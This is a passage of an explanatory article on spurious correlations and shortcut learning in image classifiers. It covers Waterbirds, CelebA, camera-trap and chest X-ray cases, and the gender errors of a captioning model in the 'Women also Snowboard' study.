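# Spurious correlations in image classifiers and the unequal errors they cause across groups of people

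## What a spurious correlation is and why image classifiers learn it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cow or camel. Developers collect pictures that already have the right label, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match those labels, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Anything that tends to appear with a label in those pictures can help the program match it, even if it has nothing to do with what the label means. For example, most photographs of cows show grass and most of camels show sand, so a program can label most of them correctly by the colour of the ground.

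A spurious correlation is a link between an image feature and a label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) use the example of a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels using photos of cows on pastures and camels in deserts. The ground is the cue, a feature that merely accompanies the label, while the animal's body is the core feature, the part of the image that makes the label correct. A model that relies on the cue in place of the core feature has learned a shortcut. It does well until somebody gives it a cow in a desert or a camel on a pasture.

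In pictures of people, the cue can be a person's gender or skin colour, or an object that appears more often beside men than beside women. The model then makes most of its mistakes on people whose setting or traits are unusual for their group in the training data.

### How developers train and test a classifier

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A network passes an image's pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a probability for each label. The result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label, so the loss is almost zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. For each small batch of images, the training program calculates which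 way to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves it a little in that direction. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch.

Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average of this loss over all training images. The average doesn't measure why the model gave an answer. According to Bell and Wang, the developer has some ideal function in mind, but infinitely many functions fit a finite set of images perfectly, and the developer has little control over which one training will find.

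Developers test the model on images kept out of training and measure the share it classifies correctly. They usually create the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random. This lets them detect a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a spurious correlation, because the same correlation appears in both sets.

Sorting the test images by both label and cue reveals the fault. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a group as the pair g = (y, a), where y is the label and a is the cue, so cows on grass are one group and cows on sand are another. These groups are sets of images, not people, though for some cues they nearly match groups of people. A training image that breaks the usual pairing, such as a cow on sand, is called a counterexample or, in many papers, a minority-group sample. Worst-group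 accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

### Waterbirds

Researchers most often demonstrate this on an artificial benchmark. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, pelicans and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The table gives the size of each training group, as reported in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). The last column, added here, shows how a rule that looks only at the background would do on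 each group.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | always right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | always wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | always wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | always right |

The rule labels an image "waterbird" whenever it contains water and "landbird" otherwise. It is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%, without using any information about the birds. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, because it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. On a test set with the same mix of groups it would again score about 95%, and a developer who saw only that number would have no reason to suspect a problem. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built a test set in which each kind of bird appears on land as often as on water.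 On that set the rule is right half the time, no better than chance.

Because of the same proportions, average accuracy rises little when a model stops misclassifying waterbirds on land. If the model classifies the other three groups perfectly, going from getting every waterbird on land wrong to getting every one right raises average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

Real networks do better than the background rule but clearly resemble it. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, pretrained on general photographs, and gave it standard training on Waterbirds. It reached 97.3% accuracy on average (with each group weighted by its share of the training set) and 60.0% on the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer repeated this with their own settings and got a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, so the exact figure depends a good deal on how the network is trained. When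 they left out the 240 counterexamples, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%, and accuracy over the whole test set fell from 93.6% to 68.4%. The network had learned to use the bird itself largely from these counterexamples, which were a twentieth of the training images. One large family of remedies gives such images more weight.

### Why training settles on the cue

Classifiers learn spurious correlations partly because they help predict the label. The background gives the right label for 95% of the Waterbirds images, so a training procedure that lowers average loss will use it. In datasets where nobody created such correlations on purpose, Ye and colleagues trace them mainly to how people select data: some groups get far more images than others, small datasets fit several explanations equally well, and some patterns appear by chance.

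Usefulness doesn't fully explain why a classifier relies on the background. The bird is a more reliable feature, so a classifier that weighed features only by how often they are right would choose the bird. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the image. In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the class. When each shape's colour was right 90% of the time, the network relied more on the larger shape. When the size difference was large enough, it relied more on the larger shape even if that shape was less reliable.

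A landscape covers most of a photograph, so it is highly available by this measure. Hermann and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds by making the background harder to use. They enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed its colour, and in each case accuracy rose on birds in front of the wrong scenery.

They also derived the effect mathematically for a simple case, a very wide network with two layers. Let aᵢ be the scale of feature i, which represents its availability, and let μᵢ measure how far the feature separates the two classes. Its predictivity is then ½(1 + erf(μᵢ/√2)), where erf is the error function from statistics, so a larger μᵢ means a more reliable feature. In a purely linear network, scale doesn't affect which feature counts for more. With the usual nonlinear step, which sets negative values to zero, the difference in the network's sensitivity to the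 two features takes the sign of a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂², so the feature with the larger product of scale and separation counts for more. By that formula, a cue that is right 85% of the time outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time once its scale is about a quarter larger. The derivation rests on several approximations, so the number is not a forecast for real photographs, but it shows that availability can override reliability in a system simple enough to analyse.

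*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that shows most clearly how strong the effect can become. Each image consisted of two small pictures stacked together. One was a handwritten zero or one from the MNIST collection, and the other was a photograph of a car or truck from the CIFAR-10 collection. Zero always appeared with a car and one always with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The digit is much easier to learn, but a network trained on the photographs alone still reached 95.4% accuracy.

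Shah and colleagues trained four well-known network designs on 50,000 of the combined images, then scrambled either the photographs or the digits so that they were no longer related to the label. With the photographs scrambled, all four networks kept a perfect 1.00 on a ranking score where 0.5 means guessing. With the digits scrambled, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, which showed that they had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks. Averaging several independently trained networks did not stop them from relying on the simple feature in these datasets, and neither did adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately disturbed inputs.

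These networks lost no accuracy by ignoring the photograph as long as the pairing held, but networks in a companion experiment relied on a simpler feature even though it made them less accurate. The inputs were lists of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one number separated the classes with only 95% accuracy, while each of the other 49 separated them perfectly but required six thresholds. Networks trained without the simple number reached 100% accuracy. Those trained with it reached only 94% to 95% on test data of the same kind as their training data, and scrambling that number lowered their accuracy to 50%.

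Both datasets are artificial, and the stacked images contain no counterexamples, so they are extreme cases of what happens in practice. Changing the training procedure can also change what the networks learn. In the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used a modified procedure that runs in rounds and found substantially more information about the photographs in networks from late rounds than in those from early ones.

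Once a network has learned the cue, standard training often fails to learn the core feature, mainly because the loss gives little weight to images that the network already classifies correctly with confidence. If p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, the gradient of an image's loss with respect to that label's score has size 1 − p. This is 0.5 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, fifty times weaker. If the background has already brought the 4,555 matching Waterbirds images to p = 0.99, they contribute almost nothing to learning what a bird looks like. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that further training can even make the learned features worse. In a ten-class version of the digit and photograph task, with little regularisation (a restraint on the size of the weights), a network's features from epoch 256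 gave about 8 percentage points less accuracy outside the training distribution than its features from epoch 64.

The 240 counterexamples still strongly influence training, because relying on the background would misclassify each of them. But 240 images are few enough for a large network to memorize individually, using details that don't help it classify any other image. The results of Sagawa and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Their network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its accuracy on the worst group of the test set was only 60.0%.

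Their shorter runs show that the network learned the background shortcut first. After one epoch, its accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to the 95% and zero that the background rule would give. Always answering "landbird" would give an average of only 77%, so the network had learned more than which kind of bird is more common. Worst-group accuracy rose to 60.0% with 300 epochs of training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a similar sequence for a network without earlier training, on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. That network learned one shortcut label faster than the true label, though it learned a second shortcut more slowly. The paper also reports that a stronger correlation makes a cue more available, so the two properties that Hermann and colleagues separated tend to reinforce each other.

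### Texture, shape and a disputed test

Texture, like background, may be an easy feature for a classifier to learn. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, argued that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognise objects by surface texture, whereas people recognise them by shape. In their best-known example, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is measured over many such hybrids as the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Answers that match neither are not counted.

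Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several faults in this set-up. The texture covers the whole hybrid image, including the background, so it takes up far more area than the shape. The textures also bring colour and pieces of outline into the hybrids, as *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also illustrates. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

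Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy survived. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. The same network with a modern training recipe kept 62% on the shuffled images. They had picked most of the test images from those that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, which favors networks. Even so, the original claim that networks rely on texture needs revising. The older networks still depended on small local patterns far more than people did, but better training removed much of the difference.

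### CelebA: when the cue is a person's gender

The spurious correlation in the other standard benchmark, CelebA, comes from the original photographs, not from pasting images together. CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces with labels for attributes such as hair colour and gender. Sagawa and colleagues made hair colour the label, blond or dark, and treated gender as the cue. Bell and Wang explain that gender works as a cue because 95% of the blond people in the collection are women. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (0.9%) show blond men, so a model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than a percentage point of average accuracy.

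On a task with two possible answers, standard training produced 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. After one epoch, accuracy on the worst group was 25.0%.

Gender is a weaker cue here than the background is in Waterbirds. Women in the collection have both hair colours, so the network also has to learn something about hair. Gender mostly provides evidence against "blond" when the face is a man's. More importantly, the rare group now consists of people who have something in common, so a low worst-group accuracy means that the model misjudges those people in particular. A wrong hair colour does little damage, but the accuracy would be calculated in the same way if the label were a diagnosis, where a mistake could do much more harm.

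### What researchers mean by "spurious"

The word "spurious" needs some care, because the link between gender and blond hair in CelebA's photographs is not a fluke. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang point out that some very dependable correlations are therefore spurious. High tides coincide with bright nights because the moon causes both, and one can predict the tide from the light reasonably well.

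Machine-learning researchers seldom apply the causal test. Bell and Wang reviewed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found four other reasons for calling a correlation spurious. Some papers do so because the correlation is irrelevant to the task, as with the snow in the well-known wolf and husky classifier. Others do so because it fails on new data, because a person would not use it, or because using it does harm. A correlation can be spurious by one of these criteria and not by another. Most nurses are women, so a model that links the two has found a stable correlation, but many people would still object to an image generator that draws only female nurses. Similarly, a texture that no human relies on may still be predictive on new pictures.

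A correlation is spurious, as defined at the start of this section, if it holds in the training images but may not hold where people use the model. This definition doesn't depend on causes or on what humans do, and harm has to be measured separately. Applying it requires specifying where the model will be used. If a camera only ever watches one lake, every bird has water behind it, so the background gives the model no useful information. But when people use an app both on the coast and in the woods, the same background can regularly mislead the model.

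## Documented cases, from snow backgrounds to hospital scanners

Articles about spurious correlations tend to repeat the same few cases, some of which are much better evidence than others. In some cases, researchers built the correlation into the data on purpose, as Sagawa and colleagues did with Waterbirds. These cases show how a model responds to a cue of known strength, but not how often such cues occur by accident. In other cases, researchers found the fault in models trained in the ordinary way on real photographs or scans. One of the best-known stories, about a tank detector that learned to recognize the weather instead, may never have happened.

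### The tank detector

In the usual version of the tank story, the military trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It seems to work, but its answers on new photographs are random. Somebody then notices that the pictures with tanks all came from a cloudy day and the pictures without tanks from a sunny one, so the network has only learned to tell cloudy skies from sunny ones. Fraser (1998) told the story this way and added that it "might be apocryphal".

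The details of the story vary. In the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's version, the tanks were in sunshine and the empty woods were under cloud. According to the blog post *Detecting Tanks*, Dreyfus called the story a legend in a paper, told it without that word in a book from the same year, and cited no source in either.

The story probably goes back to a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. The blog post *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces an email in which Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. The speaker explained how a random network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had learned only that difference.

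If Fredkin remembered correctly, the story began as an objection from the audience, and nobody had tested whether the network used the weather. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still lists the story under the title *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, although the entry links to an article that calls it an urban legend.

### The wolf and husky classifier

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built the wolf and husky classifier to be bad. Their paper, *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that marks the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. They needed a model with a known fault to test whether these markings help people notice a faulty model.

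Researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, a pretrained Google network, and took the output of an early layer, which captures little more than edges and patches of colour. They used this output to train a logistic regression, a simple model that computes a probability from a weighted sum. When they tested it on 60 more images, it classified the animal as a wolf if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, and as a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

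The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without any markings. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten images with LIME's markings and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently, and a majority decided whether each student had named snow or the background.

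Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier before seeing the markings, and 3 did afterwards. The number who named snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the ten images twice without markings, so part of the change may have come from the second look. Still, 15 of the 27 students missed the snow when they had only the images and predictions, even though they had relevant training and two of the predictions were telling mistakes.

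The training set had no counterexamples to the link between wolves and snow, and the early layer gave the classifier little information about an animal's shape, so it had hardly anything to use except the snow. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary training produces a snow detector, although people sometimes retell it as if an ordinary wolf classifier had failed.

Ribeiro and colleagues also described a fault that nobody had planted, this time in a text classifier. The classifier sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on posts kept out of training, but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same two subjects. It relied partly on words from the message headers. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class.

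### Animals at unfamiliar camera locations

People and cameras tend to photograph each species in certain places, so the background can become an unintended cue to the animal. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. For cows in a pasture, its labels included "cow" with 99% confidence. For a picture with a beach background, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another, the only animal label was "mammal".

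A few pictures don't prove much, so Beery and colleagues also ran a larger test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when they sense heat or movement. No photographer chooses the scene, and the background at each camera hardly changes. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal. They trained a version of Inception on 13,553 images from ten locations, then tested it on images that the same cameras took on other days and on images from nine other locations.

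With empty frames excluded, the network misclassified 19.06% of the images from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones. Both test sets had a similar mix of species overall, so that probably doesn't explain the difference. But the mix varied between locations, so a network that recognises a place can use it to predict which animals are likely to appear there. This helps at a familiar camera but can cause errors at a new one. The results fit this explanation, although the experiment didn't isolate it.

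Cropping each image to a box around the animal reduced the error rate to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, which suggests that the scenery mattered. But the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. The boxes contain some background, and locations also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle, so this benchmark measures failure in new places more directly than reliance on any one cue.

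Training on more pictures from the same cameras raised accuracy at new locations only slightly, from 80.6% when Beery and colleagues used a quarter of the cropped images from each location to 83.4% when they used all of them. Finding animals transferred better than naming them. A separate detector did almost as well at new locations as at familiar ones when it could use several frames from the same sequence.

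This difference matters for people who monitor wildlife. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region, both because the background changes and because the region has species the model has never seen. They proposed using a general detector to find the animals, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled images from that region. *WildIng* (2026) used the 2018 images and photographs from the Serengeti to test how well models transfer between the two regions.

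### Usual and unusual backgrounds in CounterAnimal

Comparing photographs of the same species in different settings comes closer to isolating the effect of the background. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset to test CLIP in this way. CLIP is a vision-language model that learns from images and their captions. It can classify a photograph without training on the task (zero-shot classification) by comparing it with sentences such as "A photo of a vulture" and choosing the closest match.

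Wang and colleagues downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. They removed unclear pictures, labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP model on the rest. They kept 45 classes in which the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. This produced 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

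That CLIP model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but only 70.91% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% in trees. These figures exaggerate how much backgrounds affect models in general, because the model's mistakes determined which photographs went into the dataset, so the results for other models are more informative.

| Model and training data | Easy photographs (%) | Hard photographs (%) | Drop (points) |
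|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to select the photographs) | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

ViT-L/14 is a larger network than ViT-B/32, and DataComp-1B is a carefully filtered collection of images and captions. Larger models and better filtered data generally reduced the drop, while more data alone did not reliably do so. Wang and colleagues also concluded that models trained on ImageNet are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. That comparison is hard to judge because they had chosen the photographs on which a CLIP model did badly.

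The background also doesn't explain the whole drop. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out each animal and put it on plain grey. For a ViT-L/14 CLIP model, this narrowed the gap between the easy and hard photographs from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The gap should have disappeared if the background were its only cause. Removing the background narrowed the gap even less for a smaller CLIP model in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024). Its accuracy was 83.51% on the common backgrounds and 68.04% on the rare ones, compared with 81.59% and 68.36% when only the animal was visible.

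In these two tests, removing the background eliminates between about 15% and 43% of the gap. Much of the rest may come from the animals themselves. For example, a vulture in a tree has a different outline from one in flight, and branches may hide part of it. CounterAnimal is good evidence that models do worse on some natural photographs of an animal than on others, but its headline numbers overstate the effect of spurious correlation.

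Newer models still have trouble with some of these photographs. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested SigLIP 2, a more recent vision-language model, on two CounterAnimal birds, the brambling and the bulbul. Without further training, the model had a worst-group accuracy of 36.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two birds. They think the way these models represent a scene may be responsible. An encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, produced a list for a composite picture that was almost the same as the sum of the lists for the object and the background, so the background remains clearly present in the numbers a classifier works from. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, SigLIP 2 scored 0.91, CLIP 0.82 and DINOv2, an encoder that learns without captions, 0.66.

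The size of the problem varies a lot between animals. *SpurLens* (2025) reports how much better models recognise an animal with a particular cue present than without it. For Qwen 3.5, a model that answers questions about images, the gap was 14.7 points for black grouse with grass and 6.0 for ptarmigan with trees, but zero for alligators with trees and leopards with fences. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 9.3 points for ptarmigan with grass.

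### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

A classifier can use the place where a medical image was taken as a cue, even when the image shows no scenery. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) draws on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai and an Indiana University network. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). Anyone who knew which of these two hospitals an X-ray came from could therefore make a good guess at the diagnosis.

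They measured performance by AUC, a ranking score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Sorting the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Another network learned to identify the hospital itself and was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly by using a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. This shows that networks can easily detect the hospital, but a pneumonia model might still ignore it. Zech and colleagues therefore varied how useful the hospital was as a cue by resampling the training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. With equal rates, performance didn't drop on images from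 Indiana. With the tenfold difference, the network did better on new images from the two training hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. Since the resampling was meant to change only how common pneumonia was at each hospital, this is strong evidence that the network relied on the hospital.

Researchers risked a similar mistake during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published studies took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a public collection of patients aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were older. A model could score well by telling children from adults, so the reported accuracy may have been too high. The paper raises this as a concern but doesn't measure the effect.

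### Traces of the camera

Cameras and image software leave cues in the pixels that are almost invisible to people. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail to make files smaller, and the result depends on the settings. Earlier work had found that vision encoders detect these traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why.

Researchers trained a simple classifier on the numbers that an image encoder produces to see whether it could recover facts such as the compression setting or the make of the camera. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, it did much better than chance. The researchers suspected that these facts are linked to what the pictures show. About 40 million images in LAION, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, still carry information about the camera. Among these, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal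 lengths than pictures of plots of land, so traces of the lens could help a model guess the subject.

To test whether such links make encoders more sensitive, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings. They made several versions of the training set, varying the share of images that followed the assignment and giving the rest random settings. The stronger the link, the easier it was to identify an image's compression setting from a ResNet-50's output. Resizing and camera make also became easier to identify, although they were not linked to the classes. With a strong link, the network did worse on the original test images but better on test images with the same artificial link, much like a classifier that relies on backgrounds in Waterbirds.

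The network trained with no link revealed less about compression than one trained on the original ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues take this as evidence that ImageNet already contains such links, but giving every image a random compression setting may itself teach a network to ignore compression. The steady increase in sensitivity as the link grew stronger is better evidence.

They found a similar effect with real camera data. They trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million LAION images, one with the natural link between camera settings and subject, one with a stronger link and one with a weaker link. In one test, a network had to match, for example, a smartphone photograph with a digital camera's picture of the same thing. Whether the wrong options came from smartphones or from another kind of camera affected success more for networks trained on the strongly linked set. Because the test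 deliberately sets camera against content, it doesn't measure how many everyday errors camera traces cause.

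## How the snowboarder study traced gender errors to scene context

The setting of a photograph can act as a cue to the gender of the person in it. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in a captioning model, a program that writes a sentence describing a picture. To refer to a person, the model has to choose between "man", "woman" and neutral words such as "person", much as a classifier chooses a label. The person's appearance is the core feature for this choice, and everything else in the picture is a possible cue.

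The model, Show and Tell, uses an image network to turn the picture into a list of numbers and a language network to write the caption from those numbers, one word at a time. At each step, the language network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. Training sums the usual loss, −log p, over the words of a human-written caption, where p is the probability the model gives to that word.

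### Where the gender labels came from

The pictures came from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each. COCO marks people but not their gender, so Burns and colleagues took the gender from the captions. They labelled an image "woman" if at least one caption contained that word and none contained "man", and labelled images "man" by the reverse rule. They discarded images whose captions contained both words. Nobody asked the people in the photographs their gender, so the labels only record how annotators described a stranger's appearance.

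Burns and colleagues put the imbalance at roughly three men for every woman, but other estimates are a little lower. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) applied a similar rule to COCO's 2017 training images and found 30,541 with only masculine words in their captions and 11,781 with only feminine ones, or 2.6 to one. The error rates in the snowboarder study imply a ratio of about 2.5 to one in its test images.

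The annotators often named a gender they could not see. Burns and colleagues give the example of a snowboarder whom annotators might call a man without any visible evidence. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, found many such guesses. For a COCO picture of a small figure on a snowy hill, two annotators wrote "woman", one wrote "man", one wrote "guy" and one wrote "snowboarder". For a blurred picture of someone riding a motorcycle on one wheel, three annotators wrote "man", two wrote "person" and none wrote "woman".

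The labelling rule discards the snowboarder image because its captions disagree about gender, but it keeps the motorcyclist image and labels the person a man. Guesses stay in the data when annotators share an expectation about a setting. A single guess can be enough, since an image is labelled "man" even if the other four captions are neutral. A model that guesses gender from the motorcycle matches the training captions, and if the test set contains similar pictures, its guesses are scored as correct there too.

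Annotators also made mistakes about people whose gender Bhargava considered obvious. Two of the five captions for an image of a woman carrying a surfboard describe her as a man. Among COCO's training images of a single person, Bhargava counted 615 with conflicting gender words. In 77 of them, four captions mentioned a woman and one mentioned a man, while the reverse was true in 47. Because images of men are more common, the difference in rates is even larger. Relative to the number of images on which all five captions agreed, a single conflicting caption was almost three times as common for women as for men.

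These faults are too small to explain the study's main result. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) had three people check 400 labels taken from COCO captions in a similar way. The majority confirmed 92% of the "woman" labels and 95% of the "man" labels. The rest, which included a masked snowboarder labelled as a man, usually had only vague evidence of gender. Labels this accurate can support a finding of a large gap between women and men, but differences of a point or two deserve less trust.

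### The errors of the ordinary model

Burns and colleagues took a model trained on all of COCO and trained it further on the images with gender labels. They sorted its captions into those that named the right gender, those that named the wrong one and those that used only neutral words. The table gives the results as percentages for standard training and the alternatives described below.

| Training | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
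|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 47.7 | 33.8 | 18.5 | 75.9 | 4.4 | 19.7 |
| Gender words count ten times | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Confident Loss only | 56.2 | 16.0 | 27.8 | 67.6 | 4.2 | 28.3 |
| Appearance Confusion Loss only | 46.0 | 24.8 | 29.1 | 61.1 | 3.5 | 35.4 |
| Equalizer (both losses) | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

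With standard training, the model described 34.1% of women as men and 4.2% of men as women. The overall error rate of 12.83% hides most of this difference because men made up about 71% of the test images. On a second test set with 500 women and 500 men, the error rate rose to 19.3%. That is close to the plain average of 34.1% and 4.2%, so the larger share of women is enough to explain the rise.

The model may make such lopsided errors because it favors "man" in all settings, since that word is right more often, or because it infers gender from the setting. Training on equal numbers of women and men should mainly correct the first cause.

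### Why equal numbers did not help

Burns and colleagues resampled images of women during training to match the number of images of men. The overall error rate rose from 12.83% to 12.85%, and the share of women described as men fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

They suggest that gender was still unevenly paired with other things in the picture. For example, showing every image of a woman 2.5 times as often in training would multiply the odds of "woman" by 2.5 in every setting. A setting with ten men for each woman would then have four men for each woman, and a setting with equal numbers would have 2.5 women for each man. The settings would differ from one another as much as before, so the model could still use them to improve its guesses about gender. To remove the cue, a developer would have to balance women and men for every object and activity at once, which Burns and colleagues consider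 infeasible for a large vocabulary.

This explains why the cue survived, but not why the model's output barely changed. A shift in the odds should at least have made "woman" more frequent. In the workshop version of *Women also Snowboard*, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) reported 0.265 captions about women for each caption about a man before the resampling and 0.270 after, compared with 0.466 in the human captions. Perhaps earlier training on the unbalanced collection had already set the model's word choices, and repeating the same photographs added no new examples of women. The study did not test this.

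Tang and colleagues got a similar result with another captioning model, which they trained further on 4,000 images of each gender. The share of women it described as men fell from 25.1% to 24.3%, while its error rate for men rose from 4.4% to 7.4%.

Burns and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss for gender words by ten. The model then named a gender in over 90% of its captions. It identified both women and men correctly more often, but it still described 29.8% of women as men, and its overall error rate rose to 13.56%. The extra weight increased the penalty for using neutral words but did not train the model to rely on the person rather than the setting.

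### The Equalizer's two extra losses

Burns and colleagues proposed a remedy called the Equalizer, which adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One penalizes the model for predicting a gender when the person is hidden, and the other penalizes it for failing to distinguish "man" from "woman" when the person is visible.

The first term needs a copy of each training image without the person. COCO includes outlines of the people in its photographs, so Burns and colleagues could fill each outline with the image's average colour. If I is the original image and I′ the copy, the model's "confusion" about the copy at a given point in the caption is

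C(I′) = | p(woman | earlier words, I′) − p(man | earlier words, I′) |

This is zero when the two words are equally likely. If the masked image shows only a snowy slope and the model gives "man" a probability of 0.6 and "woman" 0.1, the value is 0.5. The Appearance Confusion Loss, L_AC, adds up C wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman" and divides by the number of images in the batch. For all other words, the model trains on the masked copy with the ordinary loss, so it still learns to mention a dog or a frisbee that remains in view.

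The second term, the Confident Loss, uses the original image. When the human caption has "woman", the penalty is

F_W(I) = p(man | earlier words, I) / (p(woman | earlier words, I) + ε)

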